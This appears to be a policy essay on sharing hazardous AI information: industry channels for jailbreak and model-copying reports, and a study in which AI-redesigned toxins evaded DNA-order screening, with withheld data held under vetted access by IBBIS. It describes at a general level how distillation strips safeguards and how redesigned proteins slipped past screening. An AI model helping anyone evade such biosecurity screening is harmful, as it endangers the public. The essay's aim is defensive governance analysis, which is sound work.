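An information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) is an organisation that companies in one industry, such as banking, use to warn each other about attacks. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for one for AI. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the Department of Homeland Security was to set it up with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the White House's cyber director.

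The planned AI information-sharing centre does not appear to exist yet. In the latest public news of it, from February 2026, a senior official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency described an "ongoing policy dialogue" and had no completion date (Nextgov/FCW, *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, 2026). IT-ISAC, the existing centre for technology companies, had already argued against a new body in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. The think tank CNAS (2026) pointed out that the administration's plans rely heavily on the voluntary cooperation that the 2015 Act makes possible, so the Act's uncertain future would make the new centre's future uncertain too.

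The government has moved faster on Gold Eagle, which companies join voluntarily, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that the White House cyber director told reporters its AI companies include developers of open models. Gold Eagle therefore has a broader membership than the Forum but a narrower subject, because it deals with flaws that AI finds in other people's software and not with the dangers of the models themselves.

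### Reports about rivals that copy models

The best-documented use of the Forum's channel concerns a threat to its members' profits as well as to public safety. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation". Distillation trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher", which is usually much cheaper than developing an equally good model from scratch. Developers often distill their own models and sometimes let customers do it. Distillation becomes adversarial when someone does it in violation of the teacher's terms of service, for example to build a competing product.

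The report relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. According to The Star's syndicated version, *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. OpenAI also pointed to a memo in which it had accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American work. Neither version mentions Amazon, Meta or Microsoft as participants.

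A company that wants to copy several models might open thousands of accounts under false names and ask a modest number of questions from each. If Anthropic noticed some accounts behaving oddly and shared their payment details, OpenAI might recognise the same details on its own accounts. Both would then have better grounds for closing the accounts.

In June, Meserole argued that distillation creates security risks because a student model can acquire its teacher's abilities without its safeguards. A distilled model might therefore help with a cyberattack that the original would refuse to assist. If whoever distilled the model then publishes it, anyone can use it and nobody can withdraw it. Meserole also warned that foreign states could use distillation to speed up their own AI development and use the results against the United States.

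Unauthorised distillation is also a commercial threat to developers, because copies can undercut the originals on price and take their customers. US officials estimated that it costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit, a person familiar with the findings told Bloomberg.

Whether the agreement covers distillation through fake accounts depends on how one reads it. Its "threats" category includes unauthorised access to frontier models, which describes fake accounts fairly well. But the Forum did not mention distillation in its 2025 announcement, and said the purpose was to manage risks such as CBRN and advanced cyber threats. The agreement also restricts members to using the information for safety and security.

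If an American start-up distilled Claude to make a cheap assistant for booking restaurant tables, Anthropic would lose some business but nobody would be in danger. Members that shared the start-up's details would therefore be protecting their revenue. The safety argument would be much more convincing if they shared only the details of accounts that were extracting hacking skills or knowledge of pathogens. The public reports don't include what the suspicious accounts asked, so readers can't tell from them whether members are protecting revenue or safety. Members are most likely doing both, because an account that copies a model's general abilities will also pick up some dangerous ones.

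Distillation also raises a more serious antitrust question than jailbreaks do. Anthropic and Google still compete much as before when they both block a jailbreak, but customers may end up with fewer choices if the two companies jointly identify a cheaper rival and cut off its access. Meserole said that guidance on distillation would be "especially valuable", and Daniel gave distillation as an example of something the 2015 Act should define. The companies appear to have started sharing before either question had a clear answer, which suggests that legal doubt deters them less when their own income is at stake.

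### Objections to a forum of six

Most of the world's AI developers are not members of the Forum, including SpaceXAI, Mistral, Cohere, NVIDIA and every Chinese company. An attacker who finds that a universal jailbreak no longer works on Claude or GPT can try it on Grok or on a model from a smaller company that never received the warning. Developers of open-weight models especially need early notice because they cannot repair copies already downloaded. The Forum does not exclude these developers on principle, since Meta is a member and has released open models, but Meta can hardly represent all the others.

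The other complaint is about accountability. The companies that fund the Forum are the ones that might embarrass themselves by sharing, and its public documents mention no outside auditor. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that these three Forum members planned to create a private standards organisation without government oversight, possibly by the end of the year. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) noted that the organisation is modelled on FINRA, the private body that supervises American stockbrokers. Unlike FINRA, the new organisation apparently would not answer to a government regulator.

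In its defence, the Forum argues that members share information because the group is small and closed. It writes in its brief that the value of sharing "erodes quickly" if companies fear a penalty, a lawsuit or the loss of a competitive advantage. A developer that finds its unreleased model can help with a biological weapon has strong reasons to tell nobody. It might tell five companies that face the same problem, have signed the same contract and could share information in return. It would be much less likely to tell a hundred, and the information would be more dangerous if a hundred companies had it.

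This is a good argument for keeping the contents of reports secret, but it does not explain why the Forum publishes no numbers. Openwall handles unfixed flaws in software that runs much of the internet, and still publishes how many reports the linux-distros list receives and how long each embargo lasts. The Forum could publish each year how many reports members sent in each category, how many of the six contributed, and how long they took to block a shared jailbreak. Attackers would learn very little from those figures, and everyone else could see whether companies do share more when reports are confidential.

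Membership is harder to fix. In February 2026 the Forum planned a trial with other frontier developers, but in May it was still working on the trial and had not named any participants. SpaceXAI is an obvious candidate because its models are widely used and were cheap to jailbreak in FAR.AI's tests. Warning DeepSeek about a dangerous jailbreak would help its users as much as any other developer's, but OpenAI has accused the company of copying its models, and members would be unlikely to invite it into the channel they use to catch copiers. It would be easier to admit DeepSeek to a separate channel that carried only information about jailbreaks.

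## Restricted access to a study of AI-designed toxins

In October 2025 the journal *Science* published a study which found that AI could often redesign harmful proteins so that the software that screens DNA orders no longer recognised them. Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft wrote the paper with ten colleagues, mostly from DNA companies and makers of screening software. Before publication, an update to the screening software had closed most of the gap, but the authors still withheld some of their data and code. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Swiss nonprofit, holds that material and decides who may see it.

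Unlike the Frontier Model Forum, IBBIS considers each applicant separately, so in principle a researcher at a small university can get the same data as one at Microsoft. IBBIS has set no date for making the data public, because the toxins remain just as dangerous after a software update.

### What the study tested

Scientists who want to study a protein usually order the DNA that encodes it from a synthesis company. The company checks who the customer is and uses software to compare the order with the sequences of known toxins and pathogens. This is a good place for a safeguard, because a toxin designed on a computer can't hurt anyone until somebody makes it.

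In autumn 2023, while preparing a workshop on AI and biosecurity, Horvitz asked Wittmann to try redesigning a known toxin. Wittmann produced thousands of altered versions of ricin, a poison found in castor beans. The screening software at two large synthesis companies, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, missed nearly all of them. Ticong (2025) reported in *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens, Microsoft-Led Team Finds* that up to 100% escaped.

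The team then repeated the test on 72 harmful proteins. Of these, 62 were toxins and 10 came from viruses, according to a Microsoft Research podcast with four of the authors. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* reports that the team generated roughly 76,000 altered versions. The screening programs recognised nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the altered ones. Before the update, detection varied widely between programs, and Wittmann recalled that some had flagged barely any of the designs most likely to work. After the update, the programs missed about 3%.

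The importance of the missing 3% depends on whether the altered proteins would be harmful, and the team did not make any of them. In Michigan Public's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025), Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, said that making them would be an important check but that treaties against biological weapons might forbid it.

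A later experiment avoided this problem by using harmless proteins as stand-ins. In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) found that a redesigned protein could have the right predicted structure and still not work. AI could not yet reliably rewrite a protein to escape screening while keeping its function. The practical danger in 2025 was therefore probably smaller than the detection rates suggest. However, three of the eleven authors had also worked on the original study, and protein-design software has presumably improved since.

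### Private repair and a long argument over publication

Horvitz's team handled the ricin result much as a software company handles an unfixed flaw. It consulted Microsoft's security staff, told a few trusted contacts, and organised a response group modelled on computer emergency response teams. Greg McKelvey, then a White House biosecurity official, read an early paper and told the team they probably shouldn't distribute it, according to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025).

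According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, the team decided it could safely tell anyone with the tools and skill to repeat the experiment within a few hours, because such people were already close enough to the problem. Jacob Beal, who develops screening software at RTX BBN Technologies, saw no point in excluding them, but also no reason to "offer an open door to people on the outside".

Wittmann said the major screening programs had a fix within a week or two. The team then spent months checking whether the fix worked for proteins other than ricin. In July 2024 it told the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group of more than 40 companies and organisations, about the flaw and where to get the updated software. Some members had presumably been using the old version until then. The delay was long compared with the 14-day limit on linux-distros, but far fewer people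 try to order toxins than to break into servers. James Diggans, who runs biosecurity at Twist Bioscience and co-wrote the study, said the company had referred fewer than five orders to law enforcement in ten years.

The team took between a year and a half and two years to decide what to publish, much longer than the repair had taken. They consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts, and got contradictory advice. Some advisers wanted everything published so that others could reproduce the work and build defences, while some thought the possible consequences were too severe to share anything.

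The authors posted a cautious version online in December 2024. *Science* rejected their first submission as too vague to reproduce, according to The Tech, and its reviewers asked for the withheld details. The authors then proposed leaving those details with an outside body that would vet anyone who asked for them, and *Science* agreed. Horvitz wrote in Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* that, to the team's knowledge, no leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard before.

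The compromise also produced a more informative public paper. Tessa Alexanian, the technical lead at IBBIS and a co-author, said that the *Science* version put back a lot of information that the 2024 version had left out. Alexanian had found that the study convinced scientists more readily than earlier warnings about AI and biology, many of which contained little data.

### What IBBIS restricts, and who can see it

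The authors asked of each item whether publishing it would make misuse any easier than it already was. A general account of the study added little, since the AI tools were openly available and a skilled person could put them together. Three kinds of material might have saved an attacker some work:

| Restricted material | How it might help an attacker |
|---|---|
| The altered protein sequences | The attacker would not have to produce them |
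| The same sequences with their screening results | The attacker would also know which ones the software had missed |
| The code | The attacker would have the whole design process ready to run |

Alexanian thought the sequences might make an attacker's life "a bit easier", and the screening results "quite a bit easier". Neither would be enough to make a weapon, because growing and handling biological material is difficult even for people with good designs.

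An engineer at a new screening company might want to know whether its program catches the altered toxins. The engineer would apply to IBBIS, giving their name, employer and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts would review the request. If the committee approved, the engineer would sign a usage agreement with non-disclosure terms and receive the data. The sequences alone might be enough for this test, but reproducing the whole study would also require the code, which is in the most sensitive tier.

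IBBIS based its checks on the customer checks synthesis companies already use. Alexanian said that most requests should succeed, and that IBBIS looks more for reasons to exclude people than for reasons to admit them. Applicants need a reason for wanting the data and either an affiliation with a recognisable institution or a good explanation for not having one. IBBIS tells rejected applicants why it turned them down and invites them to reply if they think it made a mistake.

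Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme permanently, an idea it took from a hundred-year study of AI at Stanford University. If IBBIS closes, a trusted organisation can take over the material. The scheme also allows the material to be declassified "when risks subside", but Microsoft does not specify who would judge that or what test they would use.

### Open screening software from the same nonprofit

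IBBIS became an independent foundation in February 2024, after starting in the biosecurity programme of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit. Most of what it makes is free to use. Longterm Wiki's *IBBIS (International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science)* describes the foundation's open-source software for screening DNA orders, which runs on a company's own computers and sends IBBIS no data. Small companies can therefore screen orders without paying for a commercial program or sharing their customers' unpublished designs.

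Attackers can also study open screening software. IBBIS evidently accepts this with its Common Mechanism because screening protects the public only if nearly every supplier does it, and free software removes one excuse for not screening. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* lists the Common Mechanism among several promising new tools, but casts doubt on whether screening can keep pace with AI.

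The same nonprofit publishes software to screen for dangerous sequences and restricts access to a collection of sequences that such software has missed. Its staff understand the hazard in the restricted data because they work on screening, and they can use what they learn from the data to improve the public software without publishing the sequences.

### Replication and fair access

Other scientists normally check a result by repeating the work, and restricted data makes this harder. An approved researcher can rerun the study with the original code, but the non-disclosure terms may limit what they can publish. If a sceptic found that the old software had caught more toxins than the paper reported, readers might have to accept the correction without seeing the evidence. IBBIS could reduce this problem by letting a second approved researcher check the first one's work.

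The obvious alternative is to withhold the data, with no way to apply for it. A few years earlier, another team had asked an AI system for molecules similar to nerve agents and got 40,000 in less than six hours. The team published a warning but left the structures out of its paper. David Relman of Stanford University said the team considered them "way too dangerous". The IBBIS arrangement is fairly open by comparison. Ikonomova and colleagues showed that researchers can answer some important questions without the dangerous data.

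The scheme may also favour people with good connections. A committee will recognise Stanford more readily than a new institute in a country where few committee members have worked. Alexanian answers that applicants without a well-known employer can explain themselves, and that IBBIS has to give reasons when it refuses. This is a good safeguard against careless decisions, but it may not help someone whose explanation the committee doesn't believe, because the authors describe no appeal to anyone outside IBBIS.

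IBBIS is not entirely neutral either. One of its staff co-wrote the study, and its endowment for the scheme came from Microsoft, which led the work. A scientist who suspects the study is wrong must therefore ask an author's employer for the data. The endowment reduces Microsoft's influence somewhat, since IBBIS doesn't have to request more money each year. Publishing the number of applications and refusals, with the reasons for refusal, would let outsiders check whether critics and lesser-known institutions were getting access.

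Another objection is that the restrictions are futile because the AI tools are public. According to Transformer, only 3% of biological design tools had any safeguards in 2025, and eight of the 13 rated most dangerous in one investigation were open-source. But the authors never claimed they could stop a capable group from rebuilding their study. They wanted to avoid saving people the work, which matters most for the group Shevlane and Dafoe identified, people who could use the results but not produce them. As AI gets better at writing and running scientific software, the archive will save an attacker less effort, so the case for restricting it will weaken.

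### Take-up since October 2025

Nobody has published how many people have applied to IBBIS or received the data. When the paper came out, Alexanian hoped that "a number of people" would get access, and said IBBIS was already talking to others about using a similar process for their own hazardous data. No second study appears to have publicly used such a process since. The scheme looks carefully designed, but there is no evidence yet of how well it works for applicants.

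*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), a report for NTI, makes the related proposal that developers restrict access to tools according to four levels of risk. Anyone could use a low-risk tool, while someone who wanted a high-risk one might have to document the project and show that an institution was supervising it. Developers could also watch for misuse by keeping a model on their own servers and letting people send it requests.

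A separate proposal by Bloomfield, Black, Crook and colleagues, published in *Science* in February 2026, would sort biological datasets into five levels, with the tightest restrictions on those that could do most to give an AI model dangerous abilities. The proposal focuses on new data about viruses and would leave most biological data open. Yassif, of NTI, sees growing momentum behind managed access, though NTI has long promoted the idea and IBBIS grew out of NTI.

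*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a blog post by an academic at the University of Virginia, points out that universities took years to start rewarding researchers for releasing open-source software, and that most promotion committees would give them little credit for a restricted release. The researchers would also have to keep the access system running for years. Microsoft's endowment solved this problem for the toxin study, but few university laboratories could afford to do the same.

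The Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, which maintains a shared definition of dangerous sequences, has coordinated at least one other private response to a screening flaw, after a study led by Ben-Gurion University in Israel. In *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools*, Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi explain that screening programs tend to share weaknesses, so one finding can affect many companies at once. The consortium has written data-sharing agreements based on cybersecurity practice, and in 2026 it was setting up a permanent working group. These arrangements would help anyone who finds the next flaw but lacks the contacts of Microsoft's Horvitz and Wittmann, who in 2023 could go straight to the chief executives of the DNA companies.

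### Why the data has no release date

Linux developers can agree to publish a flaw after 14 days because most of the hazard disappears once people install the fix. The fix for DNA screening was just as quick, but it changed only the software. If one of the altered sequences encodes a working toxin, it will still do so long after the update. It could be dangerous if someone orders it from a supplier that has not installed the update or doesn't screen orders. The US government wrote rules in 2024 to steer research money towards suppliers that screen, but was already rewriting them when the paper came out.

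MLCommons can retire its hidden test prompts and publish them with little risk, but IBBIS has no comparable way to make its data harmless. The risk could still fall if laboratory work on safe proteins showed that designs of this kind rarely function, or if public AI tools became so good that the archive no longer saved anyone much effort. It could also rise, for instance if someone found a way to use the data to train a more dangerous model. Nobody can predict when any of these might happen, so IBBIS has to wait for circumstances to change.

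Nobody may ever check whether an open-ended condition has been met. A permanently funded archive can stay closed for decades without anyone having to justify it, whereas an embargo that overruns annoys the people waiting for it to end. A fixed review date would help. Diggans would like to see a study like this one repeated every six months with newer AI tools, and IBBIS could reconsider its restrictions each time.

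Such a review might release some parts long before others. The record of which designs got past the 2023 software will be of little use to an attacker once every supplier has replaced that software. The sequences will stay hazardous as long as somebody could order the DNA and make a working toxin from it.
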